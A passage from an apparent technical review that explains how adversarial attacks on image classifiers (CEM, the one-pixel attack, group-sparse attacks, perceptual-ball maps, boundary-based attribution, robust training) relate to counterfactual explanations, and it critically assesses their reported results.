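Dhurandhar and colleagues start from the way doctors explain a diagnosis. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but without sputum or chills probably has flu and not pneumonia. The symptoms she has fit both illnesses, and the missing ones decide between them. CEM looks for two sets of features:

- A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features in the input that is enough, by itself, to produce the same prediction.
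- A pertinent negative is a minimal set of features that the input lacks and whose addition would change the prediction.

One example is a handwritten 3. Its pertinent positive is a set of pixels that alone still look like a 3. Its pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that, if added, would make the classifier label the digit a 5. The explanation is that the image is a 3 because those pixels are present and that line is absent. Only the pertinent negative is a counterfactual explanation, since the pertinent positive doesn't change the prediction.

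To find a pertinent negative, CEM minimises

c · g(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The first three terms come from the untargeted form of the elastic-net attack, in which g decreases until some other class scores higher than the original one, so the user does not choose the new class.

The last term is new and penalises implausible images. AE is an autoencoder that compresses a 28-by-28-pixel digit into a 14-by-14 grid and then reconstructs it. It should reconstruct realistic digits better than digits with stray specks, so the difference between an image and its reconstruction roughly measures the image's distance from the data manifold. Dhurandhar and colleagues set γ to 100 when they use the autoencoder and to 0 when they have too little data to train a good one.

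They also require a pertinent negative to only add content. In a digit image, black means no content, so δ may only brighten pixels. In the shrinkage example above, this rule would also set the change of −0.15 to zero, leaving a single changed pixel.

For a pertinent positive, CEM feeds the classifier δ alone, which may contain only content already in the input. The flip loss is reversed so that it falls as the original class's score rises relative to the other classes' scores. The penalties then remove whatever isn't needed for the prediction.

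The rule against removals makes an explanation easy to put into words, but it requires a value that means "absent". Black works for digits. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest the median or most common pixel value, which is more arbitrary. The rule also excludes some useful explanations. If a bank refused an applicant because of an outstanding debt, the obvious counterfactual removes the debt, but a pertinent negative cannot do this unless the data include "no debts" as a separate feature.

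### Digits, invoices and brain scans

When Dhurandhar and colleagues tested CEM on three datasets, adding the pertinent negative always changed the prediction, and the pertinent positive alone always preserved it. These perfect rates are less impressive because CEM picks its answer from candidates that have already passed that test. It runs nine searches of 1,000 iterations each and multiplies c by ten whenever a search fails. The flip rate shows that the optimiser works, but not that anybody finds the result informative.

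For the digits, they explained a network with 99.4% accuracy and presented the results as pictures, without ratings from other people. Adding a horizontal line turned a 4 into a 9, and adding loops turned a 0 into an 8. The autoencoder made the added strokes thicker and more recognisable but changed more pixels, so the more plausible pictures were less sparse.

The second dataset came from a large corporation's purchasing department, whose staff had labelled invoices as low, medium or high risk. The features were events such as "the vendor is registered with the company" or "the goods are on a list of risky commodities", and the network was 91.6% accurate. One medium-risk invoice was for a risky commodity from a registered vendor. Its pertinent negative was the vendor being on a government list of suspect businesses, which would have made the invoice high risk. An expert agreed that such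 an invoice would certainly be blocked.

Experts judged the explanations of 45 invoices, fifteen from each risk level. They were asked whether the highlighted features were suitable grounds for the classification:

| Method | Pertinent positives accepted | Pertinent negatives accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| LRP | 88.2% | not applicable |
| LIME | 86.6% | not applicable |

LRP and LIME are older methods that score how much each feature supports a prediction. Dhurandhar and colleagues used the features with positive scores as a stand-in for pertinent positives. CEM's lead over LRP amounts to less than one invoice out of 45 (2.2%). The result for pertinent negatives is more interesting, but there is no competing method to compare it with. The question also favours explanations that match the experts' own reasoning, so they would presumably have rejected an accurate CEM explanation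 if the network had relied on something foolish.

That problem is more serious in the third test, on brain scans of 147 people with autism and 146 without. The features were the strengths of the connections between 200 brain regions. Dhurandhar and colleagues examined the explanations for ten people with the help of domain experts. In four of the five people whom the network classified as autistic, the pertinent positives mostly involved the brain's visual network. In all five, the pertinent negatives tended to involve the default mode network, a set of regions that is active at rest. They count this as a success because earlier studies of autism had found too much connectivity in the visual network and too little in the default mode network. But the classifier was only 61% accurate on two groups of nearly equal size. Agreement with earlier studies does not show that the explanations describe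 such a model well, and ten people are too few to determine whether they do.

Dhurandhar and colleagues expect pertinent negatives to be most useful when the classes are similar, as with flu and pneumonia. A microwave lacks so many features of an aeroplane that listing them would overwhelm the reader.

### Changing a single pixel

If changing few features were enough to make an explanation, the best explanation of an image would change one pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, built an attack that does this. It describes each candidate change by five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour, and improves a population of candidates by a procedure modelled on evolution:

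1. Generate 400 random candidates.
2. Make 400 new ones, each by combining three randomly chosen members of the population.
3. Compare each new candidate with the one it would replace, and keep whichever gives the target class the higher probability.
4. Repeat for up to 100 generations, stopping early if the target's probability passes 50%.

The attack needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its gradients. Su and colleagues ran it on three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Changing one pixel changed the label of 64% to 73% of images from a version of the test set that contains blurred, rotated and noisy pictures. On the original test set, where they attacked only correctly classified images, the success rate was 23% to 35%. It was 16% for AlexNet on much larger ImageNet photographs. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a dog, the attack could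 produce any of the other nine labels, each with close to 100% confidence, by changing a single pixel.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, use the one-pixel attack to argue against Wachter and colleagues, who had objected that attackers spread small changes over too many variables. Browne and Swift accept that sparse changes are preferable, since people normally explain an event by selecting a few of its causes. But a one-pixel change is as sparse as possible and visible to a person, and it is still plainly an adversarial example. They conclude that sparsity is not sufficient for explanation.

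Browne and Swift write that the attack works in the majority of cases, but this is true only of the noisier test set. Their argument still holds, because one clear case is enough to show that sparsity is insufficient. Anyone shown the altered dog image learns that the prediction is fragile at that pixel, which may matter to an engineer but doesn't explain how the network tells dogs from frogs. Browne and Swift think this is because a pixel by itself means nothing to people.

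### Changing pixels in groups

The line that CEM adds at the top of a 3 also consists of pixels, but they are adjacent and form a stroke. The ℓ1 penalty does not explain this, because it is the same for changing ten neighbouring pixels as for changing ten scattered ones. A natural reply to Browne and Swift is that sparsity should apply to regions instead of single pixels.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) had already developed an attack of this kind in *Structured Adversarial Attack*. It divides the image into small windows, measures the ℓ2 length of the changes in each one, and uses the sum of these lengths as a group penalty. If four pixels change by 0.1 each, the ℓ1 penalty is 0.4 wherever they are. The group penalty is also 0.4 if they lie in four separate windows, but only 0.2 if they share one. The shrinkage step then works on whole windows. With a threshold of 0.1, changes of (0.03, 0.04)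 in a window have a length of 0.05 and are set to zero, while changes of (0.3, 0.4) have a length of 0.5 and shrink to (0.24, 0.32).

In the main example from Xu and colleagues, the structured attack and the C&W attack both make a network label an ostrich as a unicycle. The C&W attack changes almost every window of the picture, while the structured attack changes only a few, in an area that Xu and colleagues match to the frame of a unicycle. This points a viewer to a region, but the changes there are too faint to look like a unicycle.

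Two attacks from 2025 produce more compact groups. In *GSE*, Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2025) first choose which pixels to change, lowering the penalty near pixels already changed so that the selection grows in patches. They then minimise the ℓ2 size of the change over the chosen pixels alone. Their attack changed an average of 1,629 pixels in about eight clusters to mislead a standard ImageNet network, while the attack of Xu and colleagues changed 7,265 in about fifteen.

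Sadiku and colleagues call the results explainable, meaning that the changes fall on meaningful parts of the image. They measure this with a score that Xu and colleagues introduced, the share of the perturbation's ℓ2 length that falls on the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive. A high score shows that the attack mostly changed pixels that matter to the model. The score doesn't measure whether a person would understand the change, and no people took part in the test.

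Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, go further and present some of their altered images as counterfactual explanations. Their attack, ATOS, approximates a count of the windows it alters. A window with squared changes adding up to q contributes 1 − exp(−q/2σ²), and the attack gradually reduces σ. For q = 0.01, the contribution is 0.39 at σ = 0.1 but almost exactly 1 at σ = 0.025, so by the end nearly every altered window counts as one. Because the windows overlap, extending a patch adds less to the count than starting a new one.

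Grouping increased the number of changed pixels. On one ImageNet network, the version of ATOS that counts single pixels changed 98 on average, while the version that counts windows changed 666. The increase may be worthwhile for an explanation, since a few patches are easier to describe than 98 scattered dots. On ordinary networks, though, the patches did not make sense either. The attack changed the label of a chickadee image to "vacuum" by altering pixels that lay partly on the bird. Heshmati and colleagues acknowledge that such changes reflect how the model processes the image and mean little to people.

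Heshmati and colleagues make their claim about explanations only for two robust classifiers, on which successful attacks tend to produce visible and recognisable changes. ATOS always changed the prediction of these classifiers, and the altered regions took on features of the new class. When "snail" was the target class, the results differed between the two networks, which they attribute to the features the networks rely on. This evidence consists of two sample photographs, which they judged themselves. Since the same attack produced meaningless patches on ordinary networks, the robust training must account for much of the improvement. Grouping may also contribute, because some rival attacks produced less meaningful images on the same robust networks.

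### What people make of sparse changes

Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, separate the two influences better, because they keep one robust classifier and vary only how they limit the change. Their search maximises the probability of the new class within a fixed budget, as PGD does. They measure the budget with ℓ1, with ℓ2, or with a compromise that they call ℓ1.5, which raises each change to the power 1.5 before adding them up. Eighteen machine-learning researchers who did not work on such explanations looked at altered versions of 94 photographs and ticked the descriptions that applied:

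| Description | ℓ1 | ℓ1.5 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| looks realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| introduces meaningful features of the new class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| changes are subtle yet understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

The sparsest version, ℓ1, did worst on every question. Its changes were often single pixels in extreme, unnatural colours, while ℓ2 also altered the background. The compromise beat ℓ2 on realism and subtlety by statistically significant margins, but the two were level on meaningful features. Each distance needs its own budget, so the comparison depends partly on how Boreiko and colleagues set them. Even so, the gap between ℓ1 and the others is large, which suggests that the best amount of pixel sparsity for photographs is well below the maximum.

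Ratings still do not measure whether people learn from the explanations. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a method that swaps whole image regions instead of perturbing pixels. It replaces a region in a photograph of one bird species with a region from a photograph of another, chosen so that the classifier's output moves towards the second species. People learning to tell the species apart did better when they saw these explanations as well as the training photographs. This is direct evidence that grouped changes can help people learn, although the swapped regions also have the advantage of coming from real photographs.

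Recent work on images keeps the idea of sparsity but no longer applies it to pixels. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) asks for few changes in an interpretable latent space, where each number would ideally correspond to something like hair colour or the presence of glasses. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) turns this into a score. A separate encoder converts the original and the altered image into lists of d numbers, and the score for the difference Δ between the lists is

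(√d − ‖Δ‖₁/‖Δ‖₂) / (√d − 1)

With d = 4, a difference of (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, (3, 1, 0, 0) scores about 0.74, and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. Under this measure, a change of hair colour can count as sparse even though it alters thousands of pixels, and a one-pixel change does not score higher for being small. But the score depends on how well the encoder separates features. If the encoder mixes hair colour and age in the same number, an edit that changes both can count as a change to one feature.

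## Object recognition: turning an invisible perturbation into a map of important pixels

An attacked photograph usually looks the same as the original, but the perturbation tends to be large where small changes affect the prediction. A picture of its size at each pixel, called a heat map or saliency map, might therefore show which parts of the photograph matter to the classifier. Maps made from ordinary attacks are often poor because the perturbation spreads over the background as well as the object. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell, 2019) changed the attack so that the perturbation stays mostly on the object. Russell also co-wrote the 2017 paper on counterfactuals with Wachter and Mittelstadt.

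### Penalising changes inside the network

Their attack starts from the margin M(x′), which is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The margin is positive as long as the network keeps the original label. A standard attack would minimise

(M(x′) − T)² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

where T is a negative target, set to −2 in most of the tests. If a network scores a photograph 7 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", the margin is 3, and the search looks for a nearby image in which some other class leads "dog" by about two points.

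Elliott and colleagues suspected that exploding gradients were one reason why such perturbations ignore the object. A deep network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, and in some directions a change grows exponentially with the number of layers. If every layer doubled a change, ten layers would multiply it by 1,024. An attack that pays only for pixel distance will favour these directions, whether or not they have anything to do with the object. The remedy is an additional penalty on changes in the network's middle layers:

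(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σₗ ‖Cₗ(x′) − Cₗ(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

Here Cₗ(x) is the list of numbers that layer l outputs for the image x, and the sum runs over a chosen set of layers. This sum is called the perceptual loss.

Suppose that two perturbations would each flip the label. The first has a size of 0.01 in the pixels, but the early layers magnify it to 1 in a middle layer. The second has a size of 0.5 in both the pixels and that layer, and flips the label because it changes features that strongly affect the later layers. The squared pixel distances are 0.0001 and 0.25, so the standard attack selects the first. If the squared distance in the middle layer is added with equal weight, the totals are 1.0001 and 0.5, and the attack selects the second. In most of their tests, Elliott and colleagues set λ′ to 10,000 and λ to 1, so changes in the middle layers counted far more than changes in the pixels.

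The penalty cannot prevent growth in layers that come after the penalised ones. This fits the reported result that the perturbation became more compact and stayed closer to the object when more and higher layers were penalised.

The method converts the perturbation into a heat map by squaring the change in each colour channel at each pixel, averaging the three squares, and blurring the result with a Gaussian filter of width σ. If a pixel's red value rises by 0.03, its blue value falls by 0.03, and its green value stays the same, its value before blurring is (0.0009 + 0 + 0.0009)/3 = 0.0006. Squaring removes the sign, so the map shows where and how strongly the image changed, but not whether a pixel became redder or bluer.

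### Testing the maps

Elliott and colleagues used four common tests:

- In weak localisation, a program keeps the strongest part of the map and draws a box around its largest connected region. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the true object's box is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together.
- In the deletion test, a program turns pixels grey, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the classifier's score for the original class. The result is the area under the curve of these scores, so a fast drop gives a low and therefore good result.
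- The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order. Here a high result is good.
- The pointing game checks whether the map's single highest point lies on the object.

They ran the same attack without the middle-layer penalty as a control:

| Test | With penalty | Without penalty | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation error | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
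| Deletion, no blur | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Insertion, no blur | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Insertion, σ = 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Pointing game | 85.1% | 81.2% | 88.0% |
| Pointing game, hard images | 69.0% | 62.9% | 77.3% |

The penalty helped in every comparison. In the localisation test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the lowest error was 0.41, from a variant that multiplies the perturbation by the gradient of the class score. The control, which lacks this multiplication, had an error of 0.46, so the difference between the two overstates the effect of the penalty. Elliott and colleagues also used the first 1,000 photographs to choose which layers to penalise, which may have made their method look slightly better than it is.

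No version of the map was best at both deletion and insertion. Blurring raised the insertion score but made deletion worse. RISE, which covers random parts of an image and records how the prediction changes, had the best insertion score.

A map can also do well on the insertion test simply by finding detailed areas, because inserting pixels into a blurred picture restores detail. Elliott and colleagues scored a baseline map that used no classifier, only the difference between the photograph and a blurred copy of it. Its insertion score was 0.59, better than the control's 0.54 at the same blur width and close to the full method's 0.62.

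Deletion has a different weakness. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) points out that removing pixels can produce images unlike any in the training data, and that the network's scores for such images may not reflect which features matter. An attack's map might score well on deletion partly because attacks are good at finding pixels where small changes disrupt the network.

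The pointing game used a different collection of photographs, VOC, in which one picture can contain several kinds of object. In the hard images, the target object fills less than a quarter of the picture and a distracting object is also present. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the mask that most affects the network's output, scored highest in both versions of the game, with a larger lead on the hard images. The attack-based map was competitive with the better methods, but locating objects is not its particular strength.

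Finally, Elliott and colleagues tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. A map that only traces edges would look similar for an untrained network. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the last layers and working backwards. The highlighted areas spread from the object to other objects and to textured regions, and then mostly disappeared. This suggests that the maps do depend on the learned weights, although they judged the result by eye on three images.

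Some of the remaining errors may correctly show what the network uses. The map for a lawnmower also highlighted the legs of the person behind it, and the map for a tricycle highlighted the children nearby. Elliott and colleagues list the tricycle among the failures, but a network trained on photographs of tricycles may well use children as a clue. Highlighting them would count as a mistake in the localisation test and the pointing game even if the map described the network correctly.

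### The altered photograph still looks the same

The penalty made the perturbations larger and more concentrated, but people still could not see them. Elliott and colleagues think exploding gradients account for only part of the problem. Even when the penalty blocks the directions in which gradients explode, many tiny changes can still add up to a large change in the score, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued for linear models.

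The method therefore produces a useful map but not a useful counterfactual image. A person learns nothing from comparing the original and altered photographs. The map shows that the important changes were, for example, on a butterfly and not on the flowers around it, but it doesn't show what would have to be different about the butterfly for the network to assign another label. Elliott and colleagues describe their perturbations as a bridge between counterfactual explanations and adversarial perturbations, but this seems fair only with respect to where the changes are.

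A different measure of visual similarity had a comparable effect. In *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?*, Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021) limited an attack with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in two images. They then compared the altered pixels with the regions that Grad-CAM++, which builds a coarse heat map from a network's activations, marked as important. On ImageNet, an average of 36% of the pixels their attack altered lay in those regions, compared with 13% to 20% for four ordinary attacks.

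Part of this advantage may come from how it was measured, because Pochimireddy and colleagues used SSIM both to limit the attack and to decide which pixels counted as altered. Grad-CAM++ is also an explanation method and can be wrong about what the network uses. Even by their measure, nearly two thirds of the altered pixels lay outside the important regions.

### One perturbation for many images

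A perturbation made for one photograph exploits the details of that photograph. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, reasoned that a single perturbation that works on many different photographs would have to contain what the network associates with the new class. They first built an attack that makes a network mistake one whole class for another, such as ostriches for zebras, and then changed its objective to obtain explanations. The explanation version works as follows:

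1. Choose a target class, a "seed" image and 255 other images, none of them from the target class.
2. Compute the average direction that raises the target class's probability on a random batch of these images, with a separate weight for the seed.
3. Move the shared perturbation in that direction, or in the opposite direction if that works at least as well. Then scale it back to the permitted size.
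4. Repeat until the perturbation gives at least 80% of the images the target label.
5. Refine the perturbation by feeding it to the network on its own. Find the regions where the convolutional layers respond most strongly, multiply the perturbation by five there, and set it to zero elsewhere.
6. Continue the attack, refining again every 50 iterations, for 300 iterations.

On VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the results contained shapes that a viewer can connect with the target class, such as nails for the class "nail". Different seeds produced different pictures of the same class. The attack used no photographs from the target class, so the shapes must have come from the network.

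Akhtar and colleagues use these pictures to argue against the view that what ordinary networks learn is misaligned with human perception. Supporters of that view, which builds on the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described, concluded that only robust training would reduce the misalignment. The pictures are good evidence that an ordinary network has learned some recognisable features. They do not rule out that it also relies on features people would not recognise, especially since the refinement step deletes everything outside the regions with the strongest responses. The evidence would be stronger if people had tried to name the target class from the picture alone.

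The pictures can help someone find out which class an output of an unfamiliar network stands for, but they do not explain why the network gave a particular photograph its label.

The original attack also gave some information about how the classes lie relative to one another. Akhtar and colleagues measured how large a shared perturbation had to be to give 95% of one class's training images another class's label. For the network MobileNet-V2, the average ℓ2 length was about 3,930 for changing airships to "school bus" and about 6,587 for the reverse. They suggest that the network's region for airships is compact and its region for school buses is flat and spread out, which is plausible but hard to check in so many dimensions.

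### Adding up gradients on the way to the boundary

Attribution methods give every pixel a score for its contribution to a prediction. The simplest uses the gradient, but the gradient misses a pixel's contribution when the output has levelled off. If a model's output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 afterwards, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

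Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The score of feature k is

(xₖ − x′ₖ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xₖ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

and the scores of all features sum to f(x) − f(x′). The baseline for photographs is usually a black image, which is meant to represent the absence of any object. A pixel that is already black then gets a score of zero whatever the network does with it, because xₖ − x′ₖ is zero. In an example from Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, the method failed to highlight the body of an elephant standing in shadow.

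An adversarial example offers a baseline that nobody has to pick by hand. The loan applicant from the earlier sections, whose income is 1 and savings 0.5, shows how this changes the scores. The gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, so each feature's score is its weight (2 for income and 1 for savings) times its difference from the baseline:

| Baseline | Meaning | Income | Savings | Sum |
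|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no income or savings | +2 | +0.5 | +2.5 |
| (1.6, 0.8) | nearest boundary point in ℓ2 | −1.2 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| (1.5, 1) | nearest boundary point in ℓ∞ | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| (1.75, 0.5) | nearest boundary point in ℓ1 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

The zero baseline divides up the points the applicant has earned, while the boundary baselines divide up the 1.5 points she lacks, which is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. But the share they assign to income is 80%, 67% or 100%, depending on the distance measure.

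Several methods apply this idea to images. They differ in how they find the endpoint and in the path along which they add up the gradients.

**Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG)** integrates gradients along the straight line from the nearest input with a different label to the original input. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue that an explanation of a classification should describe the nearby decision boundary, and that the gradient at the input often describes it badly. Finding the exact nearest point is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. BIG therefore runs PGD, the C&W attack and an improved version of PGD, and keeps the closest result found within a time limit.

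**Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI)** follows the path of the attack. It picks a wrong class at random and moves the image towards it in steps that use only the gradient's sign. At each step, it multiplies the change in every pixel by the gradient of the original class's score, reverses the sign and adds the result to a running total for that pixel. It stops when the network predicts the chosen class or after a maximum number of steps. It repeats this for 20 wrong classes and sums the resulting maps. Pan and colleagues justify the curved path as the shortest one in the network's last hidden layer. This justification is only rough, because a gradient step in the pixels need not move the hidden features in a straight line, and using only the sign changes the direction again.

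**MFABA** (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), short for "more faithful and accelerated boundary-based attribution", raises the loss for the original class until the label changes, without choosing a wrong class to aim for. This typically takes three to ten steps. MFABA then multiplies each step by the average of the gradients at its two ends. The attack has already computed these gradients, so the explanation takes little extra computation. On ImageNet with the network ResNet-50, MFABA processed about 52 images per second, compared with 7 for integrated gradients and fewer than one for BIG or AGI.

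**AttEXplore** makes the path less dependent on one exact version of the image. At every step, it creates noisy copies by randomly altering the strengths of the image's spatial frequencies, then averages their gradients. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. The technique comes from attacks designed to fool other networks as well. It makes the result steadier, but it could hide a weakness specific to the network being explained, which a user may need to see.

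Yavari and colleagues extended AttEXplore in 2025 with FAMPE, which alters low and high frequencies separately and weights them by α and 1 − α. FAMPE worked best on one network with α = 0.1, which emphasises fine detail, and on two others with α = 0.8, which emphasises broad shape.

### How much the endpoint settles

Attack-based endpoints usually improve insertion scores. Yavari and colleagues compared the methods on the same 1,000 images and five networks. The average insertion scores were 0.22 for integrated gradients, 0.33 for AGI, 0.40 for AttEXplore and 0.42 for FAMPE with one α per network. Choosing α separately for each image raised FAMPE's average to 0.46, but some improvement was expected because FAMPE chose α using a shortened insertion test.

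Scores from different papers are not comparable. On the network Inception-v3, AGI's insertion score was 0.56 in tests by Pan and colleagues, 0.46 in those by Zhu and colleagues and 0.38 in those by Yavari and colleagues. AGI's gains also depend on the metric. Pan and colleagues found that AGI had a worse deletion score than both integrated gradients and the plain gradient, and on Inception-v3 its insertion score was only slightly above the plain gradient's 0.54.

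A better insertion score does not guarantee that the map finds the object. On Inception-v3, choosing α for each image raised the insertion score from AttEXplore's 0.53 to 0.55, but the success rate in the pointing game fell from 89.4% to 87.1%. Both improved clearly on another network, MaxViT-T. Wang and colleagues tested BIG on 1,500 images by measuring the share of the map that falls inside the object's box. On an ordinary network, BIG reached 0.54 and integrated gradients 0.50, but a much simpler method, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image, reached 0.55.

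The clearest benefit of an adversarial endpoint is that the explanation no longer depends on a background colour. In one photograph of a black dog and a white dog, which a network labelled "Labrador retriever", integrated gradients highlighted a different dog depending on whether the baseline was black or white. BIG highlighted the black dog, and Wang and colleagues report that a separate test with altered images supported this result.

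*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024), which extends AttEXplore, goes too far in claiming that adversarial baselines remove the ambiguity of choosing a baseline. The loan example shows that the choice of distance measure still matters, and the attack determines that choice. On a linear model, steps that use only the gradient's sign give the result in the table's ℓ∞ row. One version of MFABA takes such steps, and another follows the gradient's actual direction, which gives the result in the ℓ2 row.

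The map also depends on the alternative class. When Pan and colleagues explained why a network labelled a photograph "koala" and not "toilet tissue", AGI highlighted only the koala. With "polecat" as the alternative, it also highlighted the tree trunk, perhaps because polecats do not live in trees. Both maps may be correct, since each contrasts "koala" with a different class. A map summed over 20 random classes still depends on which classes were chosen, but the dependence is harder to see. In MFABA, the alternative is whichever class the attack reaches first.

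The attribution also depends on whether it explains a class's raw score or its probability. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an attack changes the raw scores of three classes from (0.40, 0.50, 0.55) to (0.50, 0.65, 0.60). The prediction moves from the third class to the second, even though the third class's raw score rises, so an attribution based on that score would have the wrong sign. MFABA uses probabilities because the third class's probability falls, from about 35.6% to 33.8%.

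Sundararajan, Taly and Yan warned in 2017 against adversarially constructed baselines, because the scores can include artefacts of the construction. A black baseline image contains no elephant, so the scores can be read as a comparison between an elephant and nothing. The adversarial version of an elephant photograph still shows the elephant, so the scores explain why the network treats two nearly identical photographs differently. The explanation may involve patterns that have little to do with how people recognise an elephant.

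## Robust classifiers: when an attack produces changes people can see

Changing the distance measure or the penalty made perturbations of photographs more compact, but on ordinary classifiers the changes still rarely looked like the new class. Changing the classifier has a larger effect. Even with the same attack, visible features of the new class appear when the classifier was trained to resist small perturbations and the attack is allowed to make larger changes to the image than those used in training.

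### Training on attacked examples

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has altered every example as harmfully as a budget allows:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here L is the loss, y is the true label, and Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those with an ℓ2 length of at most ε. Mądry and colleagues solve the two halves in alternation:

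1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Run PGD against the current weights to perturb each example.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples, which keep their original labels.
4. Take the next batch and run PGD again, because the old perturbations no longer suit the new weights.

With 40 PGD steps, every adjustment of the weights needs 40 extra gradient computations, so this training is slow.

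*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial example to show how adversarial training changes what a classifier relies on. Every input has the label +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging all of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. The sign of the average then gives the right class 99.9% of the time, so ordinary training favours the weak features.

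An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can turn an average of 0.03 into −0.03, which cuts the accuracy of a classifier that relies on the average to about 0.1%. The same shift cannot turn a strong feature of 1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy. Adversarial training favours this classifier. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier avoids the trade-off on these data. A classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 99% has an accuracy of at most 19% under attack.

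The counterfactuals differ just as much. Flipping the first classifier's prediction takes a shift of little more than 0.03 in each weak feature, which is too small to notice among noise thirty times as large. Flipping the second classifier's prediction requires changing the strong feature from 1 to below zero.

### What the attack draws

Tsipras and colleagues trained robust classifiers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet with broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". They ran PGD against both robust and ordinary classifiers, starting from test images. The resulting images looked like noisy copies of the originals when the classifier was ordinary, but often looked like real members of another class when it was robust.

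The attack budgets were much larger than those used in training. For CIFAR-10, the attack could change an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 4.7, about fifteen times the 0.314 used in training. For the simplified ImageNet, the limit was 40, compared with 1 in training. So adversarial training makes the classifier mostly ignore tiny perturbations rather than making them meaningful, and an attack then has to change something bigger. A large budget is not enough by itself, since attacks on the ordinary classifiers with the same budgets still produced noise.

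Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, aimed the attack at chosen classes. They used PGD and one robust classifier per dataset to turn horses into zebras and apples into oranges, fill in missing parts of photographs, and make sketches look like photographs. They also generated new images by starting from a random blur with roughly the right colours for the class.

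These generated images scored better than those from BigGAN, then a leading image generator, on one standard measure of quality and worse on another. Their Inception Score on ImageNet, which rewards images that another network classifies confidently, was 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and should be low, was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often raise the confidence of other networks too. A second classifier's confidence can therefore overstate how plausible a counterfactual is.

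In one of their failures, a horse-and-zebra classifier trained with an ℓ∞ budget did not give meaningful translations, apparently because it had learned little about the animals themselves and could rely on backgrounds. This is a defect in a tool for editing pictures, but an explanation that changed the background would be correct if the classifier relied on it.

This work is now mainly of historical interest as a method of image synthesis, because diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step, became the dominant approach. Robust classifiers can still help guide these models. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses their gradients to steer a diffusion model towards a chosen class, and reports better images than with an ordinary classifier's gradients. The other line of follow-up work uses the attacked images as explanations.

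### Why the changes become visible

The best-known account comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to average zero. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation of each input. The average of the 10,000 weak features above is useful but not robust. Ilyas and colleagues hold that photographs are full of such non-robust features, and they tested this with a dataset that looks entirely mislabelled:

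1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick another class, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat".
3. Store it with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on the stored images, and test it on untouched images with correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on simplified ImageNet |
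|---|---|---|
| original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
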